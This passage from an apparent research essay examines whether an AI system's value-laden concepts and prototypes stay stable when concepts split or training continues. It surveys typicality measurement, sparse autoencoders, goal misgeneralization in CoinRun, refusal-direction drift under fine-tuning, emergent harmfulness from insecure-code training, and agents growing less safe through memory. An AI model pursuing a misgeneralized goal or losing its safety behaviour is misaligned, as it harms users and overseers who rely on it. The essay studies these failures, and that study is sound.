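These advantages are good reasons for the default version of the rule, but weaker reasons for the exclusive one. We can't add a subclass back if the system has already destroyed all its members. And a rule can be predictable but still terrible, for example if it makes the system reliably ignore babies.

A narrow reading also isn't always the cautious one, because caution depends on which mistake would be worse. It is safer to count as few liquids as possible as water when choosing what to put in a patient's vein, but safer to count more individuals as persons when deciding whom not to harm.

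### Comparing the two mistakes

We can write this down. Let *p* be the chance that an excluded subclass really shares the value, L the loss from wrongly dropping it, and K the loss from wrongly keeping it. Dropping the subclass has an expected loss of *p*L, because it is a mistake only if the subclass shares the value. Keeping it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)K. The system should therefore drop the subclass only if

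*p*L < (1 − *p*)K.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system assigns a probability *p* of 20% to chimpanzees sharing the value it gives to persons. If they do, failing to protect them would be a loss of L = 50. If they don't, protecting them would waste land and money worth K = 5. The expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10 from not protecting them and 0.8 × 5 = 4 from protecting them, so the system should protect them even though *p* is only 20%. It should leave them unprotected only if *p* is below K/(K + L), which here is 5/55, or about 9%.

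| Decision | *p* | L | K | Expected loss if dropped | Expected loss if kept | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect chimpanzees as persons | 0.2 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 4 | Keep |
| Use untested XYZ in a drip when ordinary saline is available | 0.9 | 2 | 100 | 1.8 | 10 | Drop |
| Create as many chimpanzees as possible | 0.2 | 50 | 500 | 10 | 400 | Drop |

In the second row, XYZ is very likely safe, but the doctor should still refuse it. The third row uses the same animals as the first, with the same *p* and L, but the system would be turning whole countries over to breeding them, so a mistake would be far worse. We can consistently protect existing chimpanzees without trying to fill the world with them. Under a rule with one heir for the whole value, we can't make this distinction, because both decisions get the same answer.

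Typicality can affect the comparison only by changing *p*. An unusual subclass may be somewhat less likely to share the value, but the score doesn't measure how much less likely, or how bad a mistake would be. If the subclass was already among the rewarded cases, *p* should start fairly high, since each reward was some evidence that its members had the value. The exclusive version takes none of this into account, so it would drop a subclass with a 90% chance of sharing the value if another subclass scored slightly higher for centrality.

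The estimates are hard to make, and people will disagree about them, especially about *p* for minds unlike their own. L should also be larger when the loss is permanent, because a system that finds out it was wrong about an extinct species can't undo the mistake.

The order of the steps matters too. If the system applies the exclusive version before comparing the losses, the dropped subclass is already worth nothing under the system's new values. It will then put L at zero, and the comparison will always favor dropping the subclass.

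## Do trained networks have typical members, and do they match ours?

Typicality can affect *p*, the chance that a subclass shares the value, only if someone can measure it in the system that holds the value. Psychologists measure typicality in people by asking them. With a trained network, a researcher can ask it or examine its internals, and the results don't always match.

### Five ways to read a prototype

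Each layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers. The simplest prototype of a class is the average of these lists over its known members, and members close to the average count as typical. Since the average may not match any real member, a researcher can use the nearest real example instead.

A probe is a simple classifier that works on these representations. It finds the direction that best separates members of the class from everything else, and the members farthest along that direction count as the most typical. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into many parts, called features, only a few of which are active at once. A researcher can then look for a feature that responds to the class. The last method finds the input that most activates a single unit, either by searching through real examples or by adjusting an artificial input until the unit's activity stops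 rising.

These methods can pick out different subclasses. In an invented example, a network represents each friendship with two numbers, one for how much of the contact is typed and one for how much the friends do together. The kinds of friendship occur in the same proportions as before (35 in person, 55 by text, 10 with AI companions). Contacts that aren't friendships, such as work emails, score 8 for typing and 1 for shared activity. The probe is the line from the average non-friendship contact to the average friendship.

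| Kind of friendship | Typed contact | Shared activity | Distance from the average friendship | Score on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 1 | 8 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| By text | 6 | 5 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| With an AI companion | 9 | 4 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

Friendship by text is closest to the average, partly because it is the most common kind. Friendship in person scores highest on the probe because it is least like a work email. If one of the network's units responds to affectionate phrases, an AI companion might activate it most. The central-subclass rule could then select any of the three as heir in the same network, depending on which measure is used.

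Class averages carry a lot of information. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) used them as prototypes for classification in 36 models. Accuracy was 94% across 1,000 classes for ConvNeXt-B, an image model, and 71% across 320 classes for BERT-large, a language model. Classification worked best at the last layer in vision models and a few blocks earlier in language models. *Fine-Grained Emotion Recognition via In-Context Learning* (2025) found that three other language models were more likely to name an emotion the closer a text's representation was to that emotion's prototype.

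Artificial inputs are harder to interpret. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes "prototype images" for many concepts, which the researchers made by optimising an image against the representations in Gemma 3 4B, a model that handles text and pictures. They then asked a separate model what each image showed. Without a hint about the category, it reliably recognised only the animals. The failures may be due to the optimisation rather than the concept, but an unrecognisable image is not much use for choosing a subclass.

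### Comparing models with human ratings

An average can sort cases into classes well even if the members nearest to it aren't the ones people find typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing more than 40 models, from 300 million to 72 billion parameters, with three classic sets of human ratings. Two of the sets are by Rosch and one is by McCloskey and Glucksberg, and together they cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers needed access to the models' internals, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

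They first clustered the items by their representations and compared the clusters with the human categories. All the models did better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they report an average of about 0.45 for the input layer and 0.55 for each model's best layer. The first figure needs some caution, because their appendix gives no individual model an input-layer score above 0.3.

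Next they measured how similar each item's representation was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with the human one. The table gives some of the correlations, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 would mean no relation.

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 | Rosch 1975, using the layer that clusters best |
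|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (no layers) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Word2Vec, a much older and simpler method, matches people's typicality judgments better than a model with 70 billion parameters. The layers that separate categories best tend to do worse on typicality. So a researcher who picks the layer that best separates birds from other categories may get a poor guide to which birds people find typical.

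The paper doesn't make entirely clear what these correlations measure. The main text describes similarity to the category's name, but the captions describe similarity to the category's centre, which could put the items in a different order. According to the captions, higher human scores also mean *less* typical, so a positive correlation would mean disagreement unless the researchers reversed the scale, which they presumably did.

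Testing single words may also understate what a model has learned. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) put demonstrations in the prompt before reading concepts from LLaMA3-70B. With 72 demonstrations, the similarities between concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of word pairs. This measures similarity rather than typicality, but it suggests that large models contain more human-like structure than their input layers reveal. The correlation rose as the researchers added demonstrations, so the representation depends on context, much as Barsalou thought human concepts do.

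### Asking the model

Models often match human typicality better when researchers ask them for ratings directly. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (2025), Gupta, Haarer and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate members of eight categories from 1 to 10 in five languages. They averaged ten answers for each item and compared the resulting ranking with how readily native speakers named the items. The correlations were 0.74 in French, 0.69 in English, 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese. The Portuguese result is hard to interpret because Portuguese was the only language whose human data came from children.

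Human speakers of different languages didn't agree very well either. The average correlation between two languages ranged from 0.25 to 0.71, and for professions the typical pair of languages had a slightly negative correlation. Whether a network matches us therefore depends on which speakers we compare it with, and a system could match French speakers well while disagreeing with Spanish ones.

The results also vary with the form of the question. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and drinking glasses, and gave eight models the same task. The best model, Nemo-12B, gave the same top answer as people for only 25% of the categories. For dogs, people most readily named the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. Nemo-12B's first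 five included the beagle and husky instead of the dachshund and chihuahua.

Yet when the models were given up to ten of the human examples and had to choose the category, they were right 84% to 98% of the time, although many examples contain the category's name, which makes this easier. In a third test, the researchers took the examples that people had named most and least readily and checked which one a model assigned a higher probability in a sentence such as "a shot glass is a type of glass". For Llama-3.1-70B, it was the one people had named most readily 73% of the time when people had named few kinds and 61% when they had named many, compared with 50% for guessing.

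Newer models still don't fully match people. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested whether models and people agree about which everyday events are typical. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 on both measures of agreement (0.43 and 0.51, where 0 is chance). In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), models estimated how common a feature is within a category, which partly determines how typical a member with that feature is. The correlation between their estimates and people's ranged from 0.38 to 0.85, depending on the model.

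Models may also concentrate on fewer answers than people do. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared the first words that people and models gave in response to a cue. A sample of 100 people gave an average of 38 different answers per cue. Under ordinary settings, Mistral gave about 15, Llama 7, and Qwen between 1 and 2. The models whose answers varied least generally gave the answers most typical of people. A researcher who asked such a model for examples of friendship might get the same good example every time and wrongly conclude that the model has a very narrow concept of friendship.

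A model can rate items much as people do without organizing them the same way. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and four models' ratings of 240 sentences for traits such as sarcasm and slang. The models' ratings agreed strongly with people's, but the patterns of similarity between sentences differed, especially for idioms and Gen Z slang. Three Gemma models of increasing size did about equally well. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a comparable mismatch between rating and free association. When the best model rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, its ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89. When models generated associations freely, they drew on those dimensions less than people do.

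To apply the central-subclass rule, someone has to decide whether to take the system's own prototype from its stated typicality ratings or from its internal representations. The stated ratings are usually closer to ours, but they may just reflect what people have written about robins and penguins. The internal representations are closer to what drives the system's behaviour, though they match human typicality less well and vary from layer to layer.

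### When only the tool has changed

Sparse autoencoders might seem to offer a way out, because they look for a network's concepts without starting from human labels. An autoencoder rewrites a representation *x* as a sum of fixed directions:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *f*ᵢ is how active the feature is. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing *x* accurately while keeping most of the *f*ᵢ at zero. Someone has to choose *n*, the number of features available.

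That choice affects how finely the autoencoder divides concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as a larger autoencoder replacing one broad feature with several narrower ones that together cover about the same cases and hardly overlap. For example, a small autoencoder might have one feature for friendship, while a large one might have separate features for friendship in person, by text and with AI companions. Switching from the small autoencoder to the large one makes the concept appear to split, even though the network hasn't changed.

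Feature absorption is even more misleading. Suppose an autoencoder has a "bird" feature and a "penguin" feature. It could represent a penguin by activating both, but it can use one fewer active feature by building the bird direction into "penguin" and leaving "bird" off. The "bird" feature then responds to robins and ducks but not penguins. The network may still treat penguins as birds in everything it does, but to a researcher who reads the concept from that feature, the network seems to have dropped an atypical subclass, as the exclusive version of the rule would require.

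Researchers usually measure both effects with a simpler concept, the first letter of a word. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the standard method. A probe finds the direction for, say, "starts with S", and a second probe picks the autoencoder features that best detect it. If the chosen features miss words that start with S, that counts as absorption. If adding another feature raises the detection score (which runs from 0 to 1) by more than 0.03, that counts as a split, so the number of splits depends on the threshold.

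The amount of absorption also depends on how the autoencoder is trained. *C²R* (2026) adds a training term that encourages consistency across samples. In five runs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it consistently produced less absorption than the other methods tested. The network was the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from the autoencoder.

Even two autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Those with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The result held across several layers, three language models and two datasets, although one older type of autoencoder was more stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break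 up a network's activity but not a complete list of what the network uses.

Autoencoders can still help detect a concept split. Before concluding that a concept has split, a researcher could train autoencoders of several sizes and with several seeds on the same unchanged network. If the division appears in only some of them, it probably comes from the autoencoder and not the network. A better test is whether the network treats the supposed subclasses differently, for example by giving different advice about friends known in person and friends known by text.

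### Do capable systems converge?

The disagreement so far might be temporary. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners will arrive at the same concepts because the world itself makes some summaries more useful than others. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which one agent's hidden variables must carry over to another's. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea about neural networks, the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the claim that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even if they have different architectures or one learns from text and the other from pictures. The representations supposedly converge on the world's true statistical structure.

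One common test compares each item's neighbours in two models. A researcher finds the ten items most similar to it in each model. If the two lists share three items, the overlap is 0.3. The test does not measure how far away the neighbours are.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. Others think some of the evidence is a statistical artefact. If a researcher compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and keeps the best score, deeper models have many more chances to get a high score by luck. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 80-layer models allow 6,400.

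Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the items and measuring the scores that arise by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after the correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with model size, but overlap between neighbours kept rising. Larger models increasingly place the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

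Wider convergence is still an open question, because Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score across layers can itself make the trend in overall similarity disappear. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that measured similarity may be a spurious correlation unless we have some way to tell what a representation is about. A simpler worry is that many models learn from much the same text and pictures, which makes their agreement weaker evidence about what an independent learner would find.

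Even full agreement about neighbours wouldn't settle which members are central. Suppose two models each place five birds along a line:

| | Robin | Sparrow | Pigeon | Duck | Penguin | Average | Bird nearest the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 10 | 21 | 33 | 46 | 22 | Pigeon |
| Model B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 150 | 52 | Duck |

Every bird has the same nearest neighbour in both models; the robin's is the sparrow, for example, and the duck's is the pigeon. But the penguin is much farther out in model B and pulls the average toward the duck. Under the exclusive version of the rule, the two models would keep valuing different birds.

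Shani and colleagues found the same gap in practice. Models matched human categories much better than they matched human judgments of typicality. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) compared models' and people's similarity ratings for pictures of rocks. Most models agreed well with people about how similar 30 types of rock were to one another, but only modestly about individual pairs of pictures. Most of those pairs had only one or two human ratings, though, so noise could explain much of the difference.

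Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared pairs of images generated for the same caption and found that separate vision and language models aligned better on the images people preferred. If people prefer clear examples, models may converge more on good examples than on poor ones. But people also prefer images that are attractive or well made, so they may prefer a picture of an atypical member, such as an ostrich for the concept "bird".

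### The coin at the end of the level

All these tests concern what a network represents, but the rule concerns what it pursues. The best-known experiment on what networks pursue uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021; conference proceedings 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to run past obstacles to a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

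The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, so those rewards couldn't distinguish them. Typicality wouldn't have helped either, because every training case was a perfect example of both.

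The agent's two parts learned different substitutes. The critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and its highest values to places just before the wall. The actor chooses the moves. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that it was the wall, and would have wrongly predicted what the agent did next.

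Another of their experiments looks more like a concept split. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Each new object shares one feature with the old goal, so neither is obviously more central. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easiest for them, which may not be the one people would call central.

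Later studies found the same failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The standard agent mostly got the coin by accident, running into it on its way right.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and the agent learned to find coins throughout the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that aims to minimise an agent's worst regret, the largest gap on any level between its score and the best possible score. An agent that always runs right has high regret when the coin is elsewhere, so this training should emphasise those levels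 even if they are rare.

These remedies train the agent on levels where the coin is not at the end, so that it is rewarded for reaching one but not the other. Such training can cover only distinctions that someone already knows about, just as a definition of carbon can mention neutrons only if its writer knows about them.

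## Do a network's prototypes stay stable as it keeps learning?

A prototype read from a network, by any method, describes the network at one moment. Training often continues long afterward, and a concept may not split until late. If the prototype moves before the split, the central-subclass rule could pass the value to a different subclass even though nobody has changed their mind about it.

### How far can a prototype move?

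The rule can tolerate some movement, because it needs only the same subclass to stay closest. Suppose the old prototype lies at distance *d*₁ from the centre of one subclass and at a larger distance *d*₂ from the centre of another. If the prototype moves by *m*, it ends up at most *d*₁ + *m* from the first centre and at least *d*₂ − *m* from the second. The first subclass must therefore stay closer as long as

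*m* < (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/2.

The right-hand side is the stability margin. With *d*₁ = 0.40 and *d*₂ = 0.52, it is 0.06. If the centres move too, we add the larger of their movements to the prototype's before comparing the total with the margin. If the prototype moves by 0.04 and the centres stay still, the choice can't change. But if both centres also move by 0.03, the total is 0.07 and the choice could change.

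The margin is based on the worst case, in which the prototype moves directly away from one centre and toward the other. If the centres stay still, the smallest movement that produces a tie is (*d*₂² − *d*₁²)/2D, where D is the distance between them. When the prototype lies on the line between the centres, D is 0.92 and the formula gives 0.06 again. When the lines from the prototype to the two centres form a right angle, D is about 0.66 and the prototype has to move by 0.084.

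Shifting every position in the space by the same amount is harmless because the distances between them don't change. But a prototype saved before the shift doesn't move with the rest. The table shows an example on a line, where the space shifts 0.10 to the left.

| | First centre | Prototype | Second centre | Distance to first | Distance to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | −0.40 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
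| After, with the prototype's new position | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| After, with the saved prototype | −0.50 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

In the last row, the value goes to the other subclass even though nothing about the concept has changed. The researcher has compared an old reading with new ones.

Before a split, training may also do little to keep a network's subclass centres in place. As *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) points out, standard training on broad labels doesn't constrain how members are arranged within a class, as long as they stay close together and apart from other classes. If a network has learned only the label "dog", its representations of terriers and retrievers could shift without causing more mistakes, so testing whether it still recognises dogs wouldn't reveal the change.

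### Class averages that go out of date

The most direct measurements of drift come from class-incremental learning, in which a network learns new classes in batches, called tasks, and later has to recognise all of them. In the strictest version, the network can't keep any examples from earlier tasks, for instance because they are private. Many methods therefore keep only a summary of each old class, such as its average, and compare new pictures with it.

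Later training changes how the network represents the old classes, but their stored averages are not updated. According to *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026), this prototype drift biases predictions toward the newest classes, whose averages are up to date, and the correct averages for the older classes cannot be calculated without the old examples.

Drift compensation estimates the correction from the new task's examples. A researcher runs each example through the old and new networks and measures how far its representation has moved. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) describes averaging these movements, with more weight on examples close to the old class. Suppose three examples moved by 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30 in the same direction, and their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The estimated drift is 0.126. If the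 old class really moved by 0.10, the corrected prototype is off by 0.026, which is within the margin of 0.06. If the class moved by 0.05, the error is 0.076 and the correction could change the heir. The risk therefore depends on the error in the estimate rather than the size of the drift.

This method treats drift as a local shift. *PTMs-TSCIL Pre-Trained Models Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) notes that the estimate can go wrong if the space stretches or shrinks, and fits a linear map from old representations to new ones. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, fit two maps, one in each direction, while the network is still learning the task. They penalise the maps when applying one after the other doesn't return a representation to its starting point, much as de Blanc checked his translations between an agent's old and new models.

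The table gives some of their results on two standard collections of small pictures, which they divided into ten tasks. Forgetting is the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks by the end of training.

| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 forgetting | TinyImageNet accuracy | TinyImageNet forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network as teacher (LwF) | 31.9% | 23.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% |
| Weighted local shift (SDC) | 40.6% | 34.8% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
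| Map fitted after the task (AdaGauss) | 46.8% | 16.7% | 32.9% | 18.7% |
| Two maps fitted during the task (BiCyc) | 50.6% | 13.5% | 35.4% | 12.0% |

Compensation helps, but even the best method got only about half of the CIFAR-100 pictures right. Its accuracy fell to 41.5% when CIFAR-100 was split into 20 tasks instead of ten. The researchers also calculated the true averages of 90 old classes at the end of training and compared them with the averages each method had maintained. The new method's averages were closer to the true ones than those of two earlier methods, but still not exact.

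These networks started from random weights. When Xu and Krawczyk instead started from a pretrained network and taught it 200 kinds of bird, the methods differed much less, and an older method forgot the least. They explain that people usually train pretrained networks with small updates, so their representations drift less. That is somewhat encouraging for language models, which also go through long pretraining before fine-tuning.

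Xu and Krawczyk also prove a result similar to the stability margin. If a classifier ranks one old class above another for a picture, that ranking will hold as long as the errors in the corrected averages and spreads are small enough compared with the gap between the two classes' scores. Their proof assumes that each class has a bell-shaped distribution and that the errors are small.

One simple map may not be enough to describe the drift. When Xu and Krawczyk replaced their small neural networks with linear maps, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 3.5 to 4.2 points. They infer that different content drifts in different ways, but the linear maps also had far fewer adjustable numbers, and they didn't test a linear version of equal size. If they're right, a prototype and its subclass centres needn't move together, which could eliminate the margin. *PTMs-TSCIL*, which uses pretrained models, cites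 evidence that a simple linear map works best, so the kind of map needed may depend on how the network was trained.

### Drift that levels off

Some drift is only a change of coordinates, and Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, try to remove it before measuring the rest. They take the representations of an early task's examples before and after later training, find the linear map that best aligns the new ones with the old, and record the largest remaining mismatch:

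discrepancy = min over T of max over *x* of ‖*h*_old(*x*) − T *h*_new(*x*)‖.

They prove an upper limit on this discrepancy that rises and then levels off. Let ω be the movement in the layer below, divided by the size of that layer's largest representation. The limit is proportional to

(ω² + ω)/(ω² + 1).

This expression is 0 when ω is 0, reaches 1 when ω is 1, peaks at about 1.2 and then slowly falls back toward 1. If the movement grows steadily with each new task, as Kim and colleagues assume, most of the increase comes early.

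Their experiments show a similar pattern. They divided two image collections into 50 tasks each, trained small networks on the tasks in order, and checked how well a linear probe could still classify the first task's pictures. Accuracy fell over roughly the next ten tasks and then stayed within a limited range. Deeper layers forgot more and sooner, while wider networks forgot more slowly.

However, a low discrepancy doesn't guarantee that the same subclass will inherit the value, because a linear map can stretch some directions more than others. Suppose the prototype is at the origin and the two subclass centres are at (0.40, 0) and (0, 0.52). If training stretches the first axis by half, the first centre moves to (0.60, 0), and the second subclass is now closer and would inherit the value instead. A linear map can undo this stretch perfectly, so the discrepancy is zero and a probe would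 work as well as before. Protecting the rule therefore requires measuring distances as well as checking that the information is still there.

### Concepts that a model learns well and then loses

Kim and colleagues studied pictures. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, following individual concepts as the models acquired and forgot them. They replaced the names of 500 concrete concepts, such as dog, and 500 abstract ones, such as love, with invented words so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. They trained four models on facts about these concepts, then on unrelated biographies.

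The researchers measured learning and forgetting by the logit, the raw score that a model gives to the correct completion of a sentence. If the score is *s*₀ before any of this training, *s*₁ after the facts and *s*₂ after the biographies, then

learning = *s*₁ − *s*₀ and forgetting = *s*₁ − *s*₂.

Concepts that a model learned more strongly also tended to be forgotten more. This suggests that training a valued concept harder may not be enough to protect it. But the result is a correlation, and part of it could come from how learning and forgetting are defined, since both definitions include *s*₁. If the measurement of *s*₁ is too high for a concept, its learning and forgetting both appear larger. The correlation could also arise partly because a concept that gained a lot has more to lose.

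Yao and colleagues also identified a circuit for each concept, a small part of the network's connections that preserves at least 70% of its performance on that concept. In GPT-2 Large, the density of connections in a circuit correlated at about 0.45 with learning and 0.46 with forgetting. In the three newer models, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.40 for learning and from 0.39 to 0.42 for forgetting. During training on the biographies, circuits became denser, then thinner, and then settled. Circuits don't show where a model places a prototype, so we can't tell from these changes whether a subclass would stay closest.

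A finding more relevant to concept splits is that models learned a concept less well alongside closely related concepts than alongside distant ones. GPT-2 Large gave the correct completion an average probability of 57.5% with closely related concepts and 75.9% with distant ones. The gap was smaller in Qwen3-4B (80.7% and 88.1%), but all four models did worse with closely related concepts. The subclasses of a single concept are usually closely related, so it may be especially hard for a model learning to distinguish friendship by text from friendship in person to keep both representations stable.

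### Fine-tuning and concepts that carry values

The network didn't value any of these concepts. The closest evidence from language models concerns traits and safety behaviour. There we have to distinguish whether the model represents a trait differently, represents it the same way but expresses it more or less strongly, or acts differently for some other reason.

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), Du, Fan and colleagues measured a change of the first kind. They subtracted a model's average representation of harmless requests from its average representation of harmful ones, which gives a direction that earlier work had linked to refusing. They then fine-tuned three models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue for ten passes through the data. In all three, the direction turned steadily away from its original position, most sharply during the first pass, and the drift was strong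 in the deeper layers.

This kind of fine-tuning also tends to make models refuse less often, and Du and colleagues suspect that the drift is one cause. They added a penalty that kept the training examples near their original positions along the old direction. A mild penalty reduced both the drift and the unsafe answers, while a strong one also made the models worse at the new tasks. These results support their suspicion but don't prove it, because the penalty might preserve refusals in some way other than by reducing drift.

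A direction can remain useful even after it drifts. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) found that fine-tuning can change the layer where the refusal direction is easiest to find. Even so, adding the original model's direction to a medically fine-tuned model made it more resistant to attacks by two measures, though slightly less resistant by a third.

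In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open language model. The directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Their cosine similarity with the final versions was then only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Yet adding the early directions to the finished model still made it show more of the trait.

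When two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.3, their endpoints are about 1.18 apart, nearly 20 times the margin of 0.06 in the earlier example. Staying within that margin would require a cosine above 0.998. A direction can therefore still influence behaviour after moving much farther than the rule could safely allow. The same subclass might still be nearest if the subclass centres turned as well, but the study didn't measure subclasses.

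Fine-tuning can also move a model along a direction without changing the direction itself. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses models that became broadly harmful after training on insecure code. According to the paper, the training pushed them along a direction they already had, rather than teaching them a new concept of evil. If that is right, the prototype of evil could stay stable while the model's attitude to evil changed completely, and a stability test would not detect the change.

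Behaviour alone can't separate these possibilities. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that models expressed on controversial topics during training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, changed the stances early and substantially. In a small Llama model, the expected probability of a neutral stance shifted by 0.38. Training on people's preferences between answers then changed little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, however, found that preference training did most to weaken the harmful traits, so which stage has more effect may depend on the data and the measure. *Value Drifts* doesn't show whether the models' concepts moved.

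Normal behaviour is also weak evidence that a large margin remains. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B as it was trained on harmless data. The model's safety scores held up through moderate drift and then fell sharply. A developer who had tested only the model's answers would have had little warning.

Several of these studies found more change in deeper layers. *Personality Vector* (2025) also found that the hidden states of a Llama model and its personality-tuned versions differed more in deeper layers. A prototype read from an earlier layer might therefore be more stable, but it might also have less to do with what the model does, because earlier layers are further from the output.

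### Conversations and long-term memory

A model's representations can change even when its weights don't. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers from false ones and ethical answers from unethical ones. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, both probes gave reversed results. The ethics probe, for example, placed unethical answers on the ethical side.

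The researchers point out that these probes may have detected what the model took to be the expected answer, which is normally true and ethical. They therefore trained a new truth probe that also worked on opposite day, and replayed conversations in which a model came to claim consciousness or divine powers. The new probe still reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, but stayed roughly the same on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. They didn't repeat this test for ethics, so the evidence about value concepts is weaker than the evidence about truth.

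This drift occurs within a conversation and may disappear when it ends. It still matters to the rule, because a researcher has to read the prototype in some context, and the prototype read from an empty prompt may not be the one the model uses after an hour of discussion about friendship. Similarly, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models have a direction for their usual helpful persona, and that some ordinary conversations gradually move them away from it.

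Long-term memory could make such effects last, since an agent may carry notes from one session to the next. The evidence is mostly about behaviour. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's preferences, such as impatience or concern about cost, and set tasks where those preferences didn't apply. The memories led the models to choose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents can also become less safe as they accumulate experience in memory.

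An agent that chooses a cheaper option because of an old note may only have given cost more weight, rather than formed a new concept of safety. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a change of belief by what a model states and does, which helps to spot a problem but doesn't identify its cause. *PersonaFactor* (2026) examined the hidden states of Qwen3-8B and found that a user's history shifted them in measurable directions, but it studied personalisation, not values.

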